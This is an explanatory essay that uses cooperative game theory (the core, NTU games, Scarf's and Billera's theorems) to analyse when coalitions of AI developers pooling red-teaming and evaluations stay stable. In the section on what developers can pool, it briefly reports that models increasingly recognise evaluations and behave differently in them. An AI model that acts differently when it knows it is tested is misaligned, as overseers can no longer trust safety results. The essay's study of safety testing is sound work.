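# Stable coalitions of AI developers for shared safety testing when the benefits cannot be traded

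## Shared safety testing as a coalition problem

In pooled safety testing, AI developers share testers, tests, model access or results to find dangerous behaviour in their models. Each developer hopes to gain assurance, which is justified confidence, based on testing, that its model will not cause serious harm. Rival companies have tried this on a small scale. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, which OpenAI (2025) described as a way to find gaps that would otherwise be missed. A year later the two companies were exploring a joint standards body with Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

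A pool can benefit its members as a whole and still fall apart, because some of them might do better in a smaller pool of their own. Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve through agreements, has a test for this kind of stability. An outcome belongs to the core if no group of members could leave and make every one of its own members better off. The textbook version of the test assumes that members can compensate one another freely, usually with money. This assumption is doubtful when the benefit is assurance, because a payment does not in itself make anyone's model safer. A more general version, for games with non-transferable utility (NTU), drops the assumption.

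### What developers can pool

Evaluations are standardised tests of how an AI system performs on particular tasks. Some measure dangerous skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Red-teaming is more open-ended. A group of evaluators searches a system for vulnerabilities and possible misuse, and adapts its attacks to what it finds. It might try jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions. Companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they decide whether to release a model, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field.

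*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms still consistently extract harmful behaviour from the most advanced systems. When a red team finds no problems, the result is harder to interpret, because bugs often escape teams with little access or few resources, and models increasingly recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the risks a red team covers also depend on who is on it, what instructions they receive and how many rounds of attack they carry out. A second team may therefore learn something from testing a model that the first team has already passed.

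Developers can share testers, by lending each other red-teamers or hiring a common outside team. They can also share test suites and access to their models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of access: black-box, where testers can only query a model and read its outputs; grey-box, where they can see some of its internals; and white-box, where they have access to all of its internals and can retrain it. Developers can share findings too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, has an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). *Enabling Frontier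 Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) adds computing power to the list, which would mainly help smaller labs.

Every member of the pool can use the same finding or test suite at once, at little extra cost, but a red-teamer who spends a week on one company's model cannot spend that week on another's. A pool that consists mostly of findings may therefore benefit its members fairly evenly, whereas a pool of expert time must benefit some members more than others.

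### Gains and costs

The main argument for pooling is that different teams find different failures. Outside reviewers bring other expertise and methods, and Charnock and colleagues argue that giving them more access reduces false negatives, where a test fails to detect a dangerous capability. For example, OpenAI had extensively tested its own safeguards against biological misuse, but when the UK's AI Security Institute attacked them in 2025, it produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

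Some evidence on how much a second team adds comes from a related task, in which AI models search software for security flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) tested 24 set-ups, running each twice. Together they found 265 confirmed flaws, 38 of which were found by only one model. The best single set-up found 160. This comparison overstates the value of variety, because 24 set-ups also do far more work than one. *HoF-Bench* (2026) has a comparison at equal effort on 95 known flaws. Four runs of the strongest model found 65, while one run from each of four leading models would be expected to find 68, so variety alone added three. Variety made more difference to cost, as twelve runs spread over three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while the four runs of the strongest model cost $128.

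If safety testing works the same way, a developer could get much of the benefit of a pool by testing more on its own. However, the analogy does not establish whether human red teams at rival companies differ from one another more or less than language models do.

Pooling also avoids duplicated work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that companies do not want to supply the same information to government testers repeatedly or go through many rounds of evaluation that yield the same evidence. The same applies to private testers. Teams that share testing infrastructure could also reuse evidence about how well its controls and monitoring work, and spend their effort on whatever is new in their own case. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce the resources needed for each later evaluation, provided that the earlier findings still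 apply. Future research needs to develop methods for deciding when they do.

Shared testing also has three drawbacks. The first is that it exposes sensitive information. A tester with deep access learns how a model's safeguards fail, which would help an attacker if it leaked, and may pick up trade secrets such as details of the model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who work for several companies can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses one remedy, a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a competitor. This suits independent evaluators better than a pool of rivals, where the tester already works for a competitor.

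The second risk is that test methods leak from the tester to the developer of the tested model. A test loses value once that developer has seen it, because they can then train on it, deliberately or not. Benchmark makers already hesitate to run fully private test sets through a model owner's servers, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). In a mutual pool, every developer faces both risks because each owns both a model and tests.

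Shared testing also takes staff time. The UK institute's work with OpenAI required roughly weekly meetings over several months, custom configurations and access to unreleased prototypes. Testing can also delay a release. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count the possible loss of a first-mover advantage among the costs of developing AI responsibly, but concede that such an advantage does not always exist. Legal worries are a further obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, liability or competitive harm, and Felstead argues that the mere possibility of antitrust action may deter labs from working together.

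### Players, coalitions and agreements

Companies may not share these benefits and burdens equally. A company with strong red-teamers and a well-tested model may give more to a pool than it receives. Game theory can help analyze whether such a company would stay, and which others might leave with it.

The players are the developers. A coalition is any non-empty group of developers that could run its own testing pool, including a single developer testing alone. Three developers can form seven coalitions: three singles, three pairs and the grand coalition, which contains everyone. A payoff is a number for how well a developer does, here the assurance it gains minus what it loses through exposure, leaks and staff time. A payoff vector lists one payoff for each developer. Putting assurance and leaked secrets on a single scale is a modelling assumption that considerably simplifies how a company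 would weigh them.

Cooperative theory leaves out the players' individual moves. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the theory as treating the worth of a coalition as a binding agreement about what the coalition can guarantee. Askell and colleagues instead describe responsible AI development as a collective action problem, in which competition tempts each company to underinvest in safety and cooperation depends on trust and on limited losses if others fail to reciprocate. Cooperative theory rules out such failures by assuming that agreements are binding, so a member that has promised access to its model provides it. The remaining question is which agreement the developers would sign, given that any group of them could sign a different one.

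### The core when payoffs can be transferred

A coalition blocks an arrangement if it can give each of its members strictly more by acting alone. The core is the set of feasible payoff vectors that no coalition blocks. It is easiest to calculate under transferable utility (TU), the assumption that members can pass payoff to one another one for one, usually as money. Members can then divide their coalition's total as they like, so only the total matters. In the TU core, as Bludov and Musin (2025) state it in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, the payoffs add up to what the grand coalition is worth, and the members of every coalition together receive at least what that coalition is worth.

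Take three developers, A, B and C. Suppose that each gains 0 by testing alone and that any two of them can run a joint pool worth 5 in total, whatever the third developer does. The numbers are invented. Let a, b and c be the payoffs in a pool of all three. If A and B together received only 4, they could leave, produce 5, and split the extra 1 so that both came out ahead. To keep every pair in the pool, the payoffs must satisfy

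a + b ≥ 5, a + c ≥ 5 and b + c ≥ 5.

Each developer appears in two of the three conditions, so adding them gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≥ 15, and therefore

a + b + c ≥ 7.5.

If the full pool is worth less than 7.5, the core is empty. At exactly 7.5, the only stable division gives each developer 2.5. Above 7.5, more than one division is stable, so the developers can bargain over which to choose. If the pool is worth 9, for example, equal shares of 3 are stable, and so is a division of 4, 4 and 1.

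The awkward cases are those in which the full pool is worth between 5 and 7.5. Suppose it is worth 6, which is more than the developers can produce in any other way, since a pair and a lone developer make 5 between them. If each receives 2, A and B can leave and take 2.5 each. C, now with nothing, can offer A a new pair in which A gets 3 and C gets 2. B is then left out and can make C a better offer. No division of the 6 puts an end to this, because in every division some pair receives less than the 5 it could make by leaving. This is true even though a suitable division of the full pool would leave all the developers better off than some of the outcomes they pass through.

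This kind of addition works for any number of players. Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley showed in the 1960s that inequalities of this type, with suitable weights on the coalitions, determine exactly when a TU game has a non-empty core.

### From totals to lists

The figure of 7.5 depends on a medium of exchange that all three developers value at the same rate, so that when A gives up one unit, B gains one. A pair worth 5 can then split it 2.5 each, 4 and 1, or any other way. But a joint test might give A 4 and B 1, perhaps because the available red-teamers know A's kind of model best, and A may have no way to compensate B. Although the pair's total is still 5, B has no reason to give up a payoff of 2 in the full pool for a payoff of 1 outside it.

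NTU games keep this information by giving each coalition a (possibly infinite) set of payoff vectors it can reach, instead of a single total. A coalition blocks an arrangement only if some vector in its set gives every member a strictly higher payoff. Each developer's payoffs need only rank its own outcomes, so nobody has to decide how much of A's assurance equals one unit of B's.

Benefits can count as "non-transferable" even when people can transfer part of them. Bludov and Musin give the example of two people who work together, but only one can receive the payment. He can pass some of it on, but the bank charges a fee, so the other gains less than he gives up. The pair's options can therefore be described by a list of possible payoffs to each person, but not by a single total. Transferable-utility (TU) games are the special case in which the list contains every division of a fixed total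 and every worse outcome.

The idea behind the core goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 studied the bargains that traders would have no reason to abandon. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025) traces the modern definition to a 1959 paper by the mathematician Donald Gillies. In 1960 Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg extended cooperative theory to games without side payments by replacing the worth of a coalition with the set of payoff vectors it can attain. In 1967 Herbert Scarf proved the central existence result, which gives a condition that guarantees such a game has a nonempty core.

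There appears to be no published study that computes the NTU core for AI developers. In the nearest recent work, *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) applies the TU core to groups of software agents that combine their skills. Whether the core of that game is non-empty remains an open question outside a degenerate case. The NTU core theorems were not developed with AI developers in mind, but they hold for any game that meets their conditions. The payoffs in a game between developers would still have to be assumed.

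## What the core guarantees without side payments

In an NTU game, V(S) is the set of payoff vectors that a coalition S can attain on its own. If the only option for developers 1 and 2 is a joint test worth 3 to developer 1 and 2 to developer 2, then V({1,2}) contains (3, 2) but not (2.5, 2.5).

Payoffs can fail to be transferable for two reasons. A pool's rules may forbid side payments between members, or the members' preferences may not satisfy transferable utility. Kaneko and Wooders draw this distinction in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*. Transferable utility requires each member to put the same money value on an outcome however much money it already has. A start-up short of cash may not meet this requirement, because it might pay little for a test today and a great deal for the same test after its next funding round.

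Their voting example shows how much the possible outcomes can depend on whether people can pay one another. Three people choose between two options by majority. Two of them value the first option at 10 each and the second at 0, while the third values the second at 15 and the first at 0. If they can pay one another, they can choose the first option and divide the 20 as 5, 5 and 10. If they cannot, the only possible outcomes are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15). An NTU game can describe both cases, since it requires neither side payments nor transferable utility.

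### Attainable payoffs and blocking

The sets V(S) have to meet a few conditions, which Bhattacharya (2022), in *A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form*, sets out. Each V(S) must contain something, but not every conceivable vector. It must also be:

- **Closed.** If a coalition can get as near as it likes to a payoff vector, it can attain the vector itself. Suppose a lone developer could reach every payoff below 1 but not 1. Whatever it had, it could do slightly better, so no outcome would ever be stable.
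- **Downward closed.** If a coalition can attain a vector, it can also attain any vector that is lower for some or all of its members. A developer can always waste a benefit, for instance by ignoring a red team's report.
- **Bounded where it matters.** Among the vectors that give every member at least its solo payoff, no payoff can grow without limit.

These modelling assumptions are mild for safety testing, since testers have a finite number of hours. The original definition, in Aumann's *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (1961), had two further requirements. A coalition had to be able to attain any average of two attainable vectors, for example by tossing a coin between two plans, and separate coalitions had to be able to do together whatever they could do apart. Bhattacharya's definition has neither requirement.

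A coalition S blocks a payoff vector x if V(S) contains a vector y with yᵢ > xᵢ for every member i of S. Bludov and Musin write the core as V(N), the set of payoff vectors the grand coalition N can attain, minus every vector that some coalition blocks.

A coalition's achievable payoffs may depend on how everyone else reacts when it leaves. Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games* that the standard model avoids this difficulty by assuming that outsiders cannot stop a coalition from reaching the payoffs in V(S).

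### Three developers with lopsided tests

Suppose three hypothetical developers, 1, 2 and 3, each gain 0 by testing alone. Any two can run a joint test, but it benefits one more than the other. For example, developer 2's red-teamers might know most about models like developer 1's, developer 3's about models like developer 2's, and developer 1's about models like developer 3's. All three can also run a full pool that gives each the same payoff, g.

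| Arrangement | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 test together | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 test together | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 test together | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Full pool | g | g | g |

The grand coalition can choose any row of the table, because it can copy a pair's test and leave the third developer at 0. It cannot mix rows by, for example, rotating through the three pair tests, which would give each developer an average of 5/3. This restriction puts the example outside Aumann's original definition. Each pair produces 5 in total, as in the earlier example with money, but here its members cannot redivide it.

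Negative payoffs do not affect the core because a player acting alone gets 0. Bludov (2026) explains in *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* that a player with a negative payoff would leave by itself, and a coalition can block a non-negative payoff vector only by offering every member a positive payoff.

Let g = 2.2. No developer would leave the full pool to test alone, which yields 0. Developer 1 would get 3 by leaving with developer 2, but developer 2 would refuse because its payoff would drop from 2.2 to 2. For the same reason, developer 3 would refuse to leave with developer 2, and developer 1 would refuse to leave with developer 3. The full pool could instead copy one of the pair tests, but the developer left out would get 0. None of the seven coalitions blocks (2.2, 2.2, 2.2), so it is in the core.

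Now let g = 1. Testing alone is still worse than the full pool. But developers 1 and 2 can leave and get 3 and 2 instead of 1 each, and the other two pairs can do just as well. Every pair therefore blocks (1, 1, 1), though one blocking pair would be enough to put it outside the core. The grand coalition does not block it, because any switch to a pair test would hurt the developer left out. The two cases divide at g = 2.

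### Why every member must gain

Blocking requires a strict gain for every member because a developer that gains nothing has no reason to leave. For example, the full pool can attain the payoff vector (2.2, 2.2, 2) at g = 2.2 if developer 3 wastes part of its benefit. Developers 2 and 3 could leave and get 3 and 2. Developer 2 would gain, but developer 3 would still get 2, so the pair does not block and the vector is in the core.

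If payoffs were freely transferable, the distinction would not matter, because developer 2 could give developer 3 a little of its gain and both would be better off. Many theorists assume something similar even for NTU games. They assume non-levelness, which means that whenever a coalition can make one member better off without making the others worse off, it can also make all of them better off. Bhattacharya objects that this assumption "implicitly smuggled in" some transferability. The lopsided tests fail the condition because nothing developer 2 gives up makes developer 3 safer.

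The strict rule counts an arrangement as stable even when it rests on a tie. Such an arrangement is fragile, because any small favour that developer 2 could do for developer 3 would break it. If companies that cannot trade assurance can still trade minor favours, a core arrangement is more convincing when the members who refuse to leave would lose something by leaving, as they would at (2.2, 2.2, 2.2).

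### What members can count on

If the developers have agreed on an arrangement in the core, three guarantees follow from the definition, one for each size of coalition.

No developer gets less than it could by testing alone, because a developer that did would block the arrangement by itself. No smaller group can run a separate pool that gives all its members more. Developers may still prefer a smaller pool to the full one. At g = 2.2, each developer would get 3 with its favourite partner, but it stays in the full pool because that partner would not leave with it. Finally, no other plan for the full pool gives every developer more, because the grand coalition of all developers would then block the current plan by switching to the better one.

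The value of these guarantees depends on the developers' alternatives. Bhattacharya lists antimonotonicity as a property of the core. If the smaller coalitions lose options while the grand coalition keeps all of its own, every arrangement that was in the core remains there, and others may join it. For example, if a competition authority permitted joint testing only in a pool open to the whole industry, pairs could no longer test separately, and at g = 1 the outcome (1, 1, 1) would become stable even though no developer had gained anything. A stable pool may therefore be a good one, or its members may just lack a better alternative.

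### Pareto efficiency and Nash equilibrium

An outcome can be Pareto efficient without being in the core, and core outcomes are not always Pareto efficient. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other feasible outcome makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. At g = 1, the full pool's (1, 1, 1) is Pareto efficient because every alternative leaves one developer with 0, but it is not in the core because any pair would do better by leaving. At g = 2.2, the vector (2.2, 2.2, 2) is in the core even though developer 3 could get 2.2 without making anyone else worse off. Core outcomes only have to meet the weaker condition that no feasible alternative is better for every developer.

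A high total does not make the full pool stable either. With g = 1.9, the full pool yields 5.7, against 5 for any pair, yet every pair still blocks it. Mathur, Sankar and Mandayam (2008), in *Coalitions in Cooperative Wireless Networks*, found the same pattern in a model of three transmitters that share a receiver. Their total data rate is highest when all three cooperate. But if each group divides its rate equally, the group of three is stable only when their signals have similar strength. Otherwise, some transmitters do better by excluding a weak one. A testing pool with one developer far behind the others could face a similar problem if its rules fixed equal shares.

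A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating while the others keep to theirs. Suppose that each developer announces which pool it wants to join, and that a pool forms only if all its intended members announce it. At g = 1, it is a Nash equilibrium for all three to announce the full pool, because a developer that changed its announcement would end up alone with 0. The core rules this outcome out, since two developers can change their plans together. (Strong Nash equilibrium, a stricter concept, also considers joint deviations.)

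The core also differs from Nash equilibrium in assuming that agreements are binding. In a Nash equilibrium, each player keeps to its strategy because it would not gain by changing it alone. At g = 2.2, a developer might accept the others' help and then quietly hold back its own best red-teamers. If it gained by doing so, the full pool would be in the core but would not be a Nash equilibrium of a game without enforceable contracts.

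Aumann noted that the core, Pareto optimality and Nash equilibrium all come from the general idea of an outcome from which there is no tendency to move away. They differ in who can move and what moving involves.

### Rankings are enough

Payoffs in an NTU game need only rank each developer's own options, because blocking never compares one developer's payoff with another's. At g = 2.2 the rankings are:

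| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | pair with 2 | full pool | pair with 3 | alone |
| Developer 2 | pair with 3 | full pool | pair with 1 | alone |
| Developer 3 | pair with 1 | full pool | pair with 2 | alone |

Every possible pair contains one developer who ranks it below the full pool, so no pair leaves. At g = 1 the full pool drops to third place for everyone, and both members of each pair prefer the pair to the full pool. The argument now depends only on how developers rank the groups. It resembles the treatment of hedonic games, in which players have preferences over the groups they could belong to. The lecture notes *Non-Transferable Utility Games (NTU games)* use hedonic games as the simplest introduction to NTU games.

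More generally, each developer's payoffs can be replaced with any strictly increasing function of them, and the function can differ between developers. The inequality yᵢ > xᵢ holds after the change exactly when it held before, so the same coalitions block the same arrangements. *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (Shapley, 1972) therefore uses only the order of payoffs and which outcomes lie near one another, and never adds payoffs up.

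Totals depend on the units each developer uses. If developer 2 reports its assurance in units a hundred times smaller, its payoff of 2 becomes 200 and the total for developers 1 and 2 becomes 203, while the total for developers 3 and 1 is still 5. Pekeč (1996), in *Meaningful and Meaningless Solutions for Cooperative N-person Games*, warns that statements about the core of a game built from such values can be true or false depending on the choice of scale. This matters for safety testing because assurance has no accepted unit, and each company would probably measure its own differently.

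The NTU core still requires each company to be able to rank a well-tested model with some leaked secrets against a less tested one with none. A company whose safety and commercial teams disagree may have no consistent ranking. Border's *A Core Existence Theorem for Games Without Ordered Preferences* relaxes this requirement by extending the theory to players whose preferences do not form an order.

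### Fairness and the choice between stable arrangements

Rankings don't show how strongly a developer prefers one outcome to another, which limits the core's use in judging fairness. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, argues that a theory of bargaining values needs more than a ranking, because negotiators have to decide how badly they want something as well as what they want.

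A stable arrangement can be very unequal. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core* (Predtetchinski and Herings, 2004) includes a three-player example taken from earlier work. Players 1 and 2 can divide a total of 2 between them however they like, and every other smaller coalition can get its members no more than 0. The grand coalition can give players 1 and 2 up to 1 each, and player 3 nothing. The only core outcome is (1, 1, 0). In a testing pool with these payoffs, two companies would benefit and the third would belong without gaining any assurance.

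Making such an outcome more equal can destroy its stability. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) is about agents who cooperate without being able to communicate. It gives an example with three players who each get 3 if they reach no compromise. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise that maximises the product of the players' gains, gives them about 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. But the first two players can secure 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they would leave. The payoffs (5, 5, 3) are stable, but the third player gains nothing.

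The stable outcome is not obviously less fair than the bargaining solution here. The third player can do little for the others, yet it would gain the most under the bargaining solution. A developer with weak red-teamers and a model that badly needs testing would be in much the same position, and people could reasonably disagree about what the stronger companies owe it.

Many arrangements are often stable at once, and the core does not determine which to choose. Suppose the full pool can run its programme with payoffs (2.2, 2.2, 2.2) or give developer 1's model extra attention, with payoffs (2.6, 2.1, 2.1). Both are in the core, because if any pair left, at least one of its members would fall to 2. Developer 1 prefers the second plan and the other two prefer the first, so the developers would still have to bargain. Serrano observes that the core is usually large and often contains outcomes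 in which players fare very differently.

### Reaching and keeping an agreement

The core describes agreements that no group would overturn once everyone had made them, but not how companies that now test alone would reach them. In the announcement game above, everyone announcing solo testing is also a Nash equilibrium, because one developer cannot form a pool by itself.

Serrano describes a bargaining procedure by Perry and Reny that tries to supply the missing process. Any player can propose a coalition and payoffs for it at any moment, and the coalition leaves if all its members accept. With transferable utility, and if the game and all its subgames have non-empty cores, a class of equilibria of this procedure leads exactly to the core. This gives some support to the core as a prediction, but the result covers games with money, and negotiations between rival AI companies may be much more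 restricted than this procedure.

Checking whether an agreement is in the core can also be difficult. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) studies players who pool resources to produce goods, and shows that deciding whether a given outcome has a blocking coalition can be as hard as three-dimensional matching, a standard computationally hard problem. Six AI developers can form only 63 coalitions, so the number of coalitions is unlikely to be the obstacle. Finding out what each coalition could achieve would be much harder, because most of them have never pooled their resources.

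Being in the core also does not enforce an agreement. It would take contracts, inspections or the fear of losing access to the pool to make a developer provide the testers and model access it had promised. Serrano places self-enforcing agreements in non-cooperative game theory, which models each player's individual moves.

### Stable pools and public safety

The players in the example are developers, and their payoffs measure what testing is worth to them. People whom a dangerous model might harm are not players, so they cannot block an agreement. Even a player can be made worse off by an agreement between others. In another of Treutlein's examples, two players who cooperate raise their own payoffs from 5 to 8 and reduce the third player's from 15 to 5. The public is in a weaker position than that third player because the calculation leaves out its losses.

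As well as allowing weak testing into the core, this can keep strong testing out. Suppose that the full pool's payoff of 2.2 comes from fairly light tests, and that more thorough tests would catch more dangerous behaviour but delay every release, leaving each developer with 2.1. All three developers prefer the light tests, so as a grand coalition they block the thorough ones. They would do so whether the thorough tests would prevent a minor nuisance or a catastrophe, unless they themselves would bear some of the harm.

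Liability for accidents, a legal minimum standard or customers who insist on evidence of safety could each change the developers' payoffs enough to change the result. If skipping the thorough tests cost each developer an expected 0.3 in damages, the light regime would be worth 1.9 to each. The thorough regime, worth 2.1, would then be in the core, provided that no pair could gain more by leaving than it could before.

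## When no stable arrangement exists

In the three-developer example, every pair blocks the full pool when the common payoff g is below 2. The pair tests do not last either. Suppose developers 1 and 2 are testing together, for payoffs of 3 and 2. Developer 3, which has nothing, can offer developer 2 a joint test worth 3 to developer 2 and 2 to itself. Both gain, so developer 2 switches and developer 1 is on its own. Developer 1 then offers developer 3 a joint test, which raises developer 3's payoff from 2 to 3. Developer 2 now has nothing, but can win developer 1 back with a joint test that raises developer 1's payoff from 2 to 3. This restores the original pair, and the cycle can start over.

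The grand coalition's only other options are wasteful versions of these, which the same pairs block, so the core is empty. In the earlier cycle with money, a developer left out could offer a partner any share of their joint 5. Here each joint test has fixed payoffs, so the offers come in the same order every time. If g is 1.9 and each pair lasts equally long, each developer averages 5/3, or about 1.67, and all three would have done better to stay in the full pool.

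When the core is empty, some group of companies could do better by itself whatever the companies agree on, given the assumed payoffs. They might still settle on an arrangement because negotiation is slow, or because they expect a new partner to desert them in turn.

Economists know this cycle from the roommate problem, in which people pair off to share rooms. Echenique, Goel and Lee (2022), in *Stable allocations in discrete economies*, give a three-person example with the same circular preferences. They also construct a cycle from trade alone. Three people each own a left shoe and a right shoe, and every worthwhile swap involves only two of them. After any such swap, one of the two traders would rather have traded with the third person, who would have agreed.

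### Balanced families

Checking every option by hand is easy with three developers and a handful of tests. The general method starts from an imaginary timetable. Each developer has one unit of staff time, which it can divide among several coalitions. A coalition S operates at an intensity λ(S), which means that each of its members gives it that share of their time. A family of coalitions is balanced if some set of non-negative intensities uses up everyone's time exactly. For every developer i,

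Σ λ(S) = 1, summing over the coalitions S in the family that contain i.

Bludov and Musin take this interpretation from earlier work by V. I. Danilov. The three pairs form a balanced family because each developer can give half its time to each of its two partners. Non-overlapping coalitions that cover everyone also form a balanced family, such as developers 1 and 2 together and developer 3 alone, each at full intensity. But the pairs {1,2} and {2,3} do not, because developers 1 and 3 would each have to spend all their time with developer 2, which would need twice the time it has. The intensities can also differ within a family. With four developers, the group {1,2,3} can run at two thirds while each of its members spends the remaining third of its time paired with developer 4.

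Now take any payoff vector x. Write x ∈ V(S) if S can attain the payoffs that x gives to its own members, whatever x gives to everyone else. A game is balanced if the following holds for every balanced family:

if x ∈ V(S) for every coalition S in the family, then x ∈ V(N).

In other words, if each coalition in the family could provide its members' part of x by working full-time, then the grand coalition N must be able to provide all of x. This requirement is natural given the timetable. If payoffs rose in proportion to time, developer i would get λ(S) times xᵢ from each of its coalitions S, and these amounts would add up to xᵢ. In a balanced game, the grand coalition does at least as well as any such part-time scheme, whether or not developers could run the scheme in reality.

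When members can transfer payoffs freely, the grand coalition must be worth at least the sum, over the coalitions S, of λ(S) times the worth of S. For three pairs worth 5 each, at intensity λ(S) = 1/2, this sum is 3 × 1/2 × 5 = 7.5, the same threshold as before.

### Scarf's theorem

Scarf proved in *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967) that every balanced NTU game has a non-empty core.

Applying the theorem to the three developers requires checking the balanced families. Bludov shows that it is enough to consider sets of intensities with no more active coalitions than players. Families that include the grand coalition pass automatically. So do families of separate coalitions, such as a pair and a lone developer, because the grand coalition can copy them. That leaves the family of the three pairs. Developer 1 gets 3 with developer 2 and only 2 with developer 3, so any payoff it can get in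 both pairs is at most 2. The same is true of the other two developers, so the three pairs jointly allow at most (2, 2, 2).

The grand coalition cannot provide (2, 2, 2) by copying a pair test, because that would give one developer 0. It has to use the full pool, which provides these payoffs only if g ≥ 2. The game is therefore balanced exactly when g ≥ 2. The cycle shows that the core is empty at any lower g, so Scarf's condition gives the exact threshold in this example.

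In outline, the proof is geometric and starts with the region of all payoff vectors that at least one coalition could provide to its own members. No coalition can block a point on the outer edge of this region, because if it could give all its members strictly more, the point would lie inside the region. If we label each point on the edge with the coalitions that can attain it, the labels of at least one point form a balanced family. In a balanced game, the grand coalition can attain that point too, so the point belongs to the core because no coalition can block it.

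The hard part is to show that a point with balanced labels exists. *On Kakutani's fixed point theorem, the K-K-M-S theorem and the core* (Shapley and Vohra, 1991) does this by adjusting the players' shares. Each list of shares determines a point on the edge where payoffs are in those proportions. If the coalitions that can attain this point rely too heavily on one player, that player's share goes up. Kakutani's theorem, a standard result about mappings that leave some point in place, guarantees that the adjustment stops at some list of shares. With these shares, no player is in excess demand, and the labels balance. Shapley and Vohra note that economists use similar mappings to prove that markets have an equilibrium.

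Scarf's proof was a procedure for finding core points. He approximated each coalition's options by a finite list, then searched the lists with a version of the simplex method that uses only the order of payoffs. The simplex method is the classic algorithm for linear programming. Shapley later gave another path-following proof, based on a lemma about labelled triangles. In 2026 Bludov used a single argument about overlapping sets to derive both Scarf's theorem and linear programming duality, which Bondareva had used for games with money.

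The theorem can also show which preferences rule out cycles. Echenique and colleagues use it to show that a core allocation always exists when people trade indivisible items and care only about how many items they receive that they find acceptable. So if companies traded whole weeks of red-team time, and each cared only about how many useful weeks it received, some set of trades would be stable. The lopsided tests do not meet this condition, because each developer finds both partners useful but prefers one of them.

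### Stable pools that fail the test

A game can have a non-empty core without being balanced. Let g = 1.9, and suppose the full pool has one further plan, with payoffs (2, 3, 1). The game is not balanced, since the full pool still cannot provide (2, 2, 2). Yet (2, 3, 1) is in the core, so an unequal pool can be stable where an equal one is not. Developer 3 gets the least and would like to leave with either partner, but neither would agree. Developer 2 already has 3, the most it can get anywhere, and developer 1 already has 2, which is all it would get from testing with developer 3. Developers 1 and 2 will not leave together, because developer 2 would drop to 2.

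Scarf's condition misses this case because it assumes that all the members of a coalition contribute the same amount of time. Louis Billera dropped this assumption in 1970. In his version each coalition S has a list of non-negative weights π(S), one for each member, which add up to 1 and describe how much each contributes. A family is π-balanced if there are non-negative intensities such that

Σ λ(S) π(S) = π(N), summing over the coalitions in the family.

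Let π assign weights to the members of each coalition. The game is π-balanced if, for every π-balanced family of coalitions, the grand coalition can attain any payoff vector that every coalition in the family can attain. If this holds for some choice of weights, the core is non-empty. Scarf's condition is the special case in which the members of each coalition have equal weights.

The game with the extra plan meets the weighted condition, even though it fails Scarf's. Suitable weights are equal for all three developers in the full pool and equal for developers 1 and 2 as a pair. In a pair with developer 3, the partner contributes four hours for each hour of developer 3's. Each partner can then use at most a quarter of developer 3's time, even by working with it full-time, and the two together can use at most half. Any π-balanced family without the full pool must therefore include developer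 3 on its own, which limits developer 3's payoff to 0. If the family also includes the pair {1,2}, developers 1 and 2 can have at most 3 and 2, which the full pool can match by copying their test. If it does not, they can have at most 2 and 3, which the new plan provides.

Billera also found a game for which no fixed weights can show that the core is nonempty. It is the three-player game described earlier, whose only core point is (1, 1, 0). Players 1 and 2 can divide a total of 2 freely between themselves. The grand coalition can attain at most (1, 1, 0), and every other coalition can attain at most 0 for each member.

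The vector (2, 0, 0) shows that the game is not balanced. Players 1 and 2 can together attain their part of it by giving everything to player 1, and player 3 can attain 0 alone. These two coalitions cover everyone, so balancedness would require the grand coalition to attain (2, 0, 0), but it can give player 1 no more than 1. Predtetchinski and Herings explain why changing the weights does not help. If player 1 contributes more than player 2 to their pair, player 2 has time left over to spend alone. The pair, player 2 alone and player 3 alone then form a π-balanced family, and each coalition can still attain its part of (2, 0, 0). If player 2 contributes more, the same problem arises with (0, 2, 0).

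A testing pool would resemble this game if its rules capped the benefit to any one member. Two companies working as a pair might be able to concentrate all their effort on one model, but they could not do so inside the full pool. This option does not make an equal division in the full pool unstable, because the company that gave up its share would be worse off.

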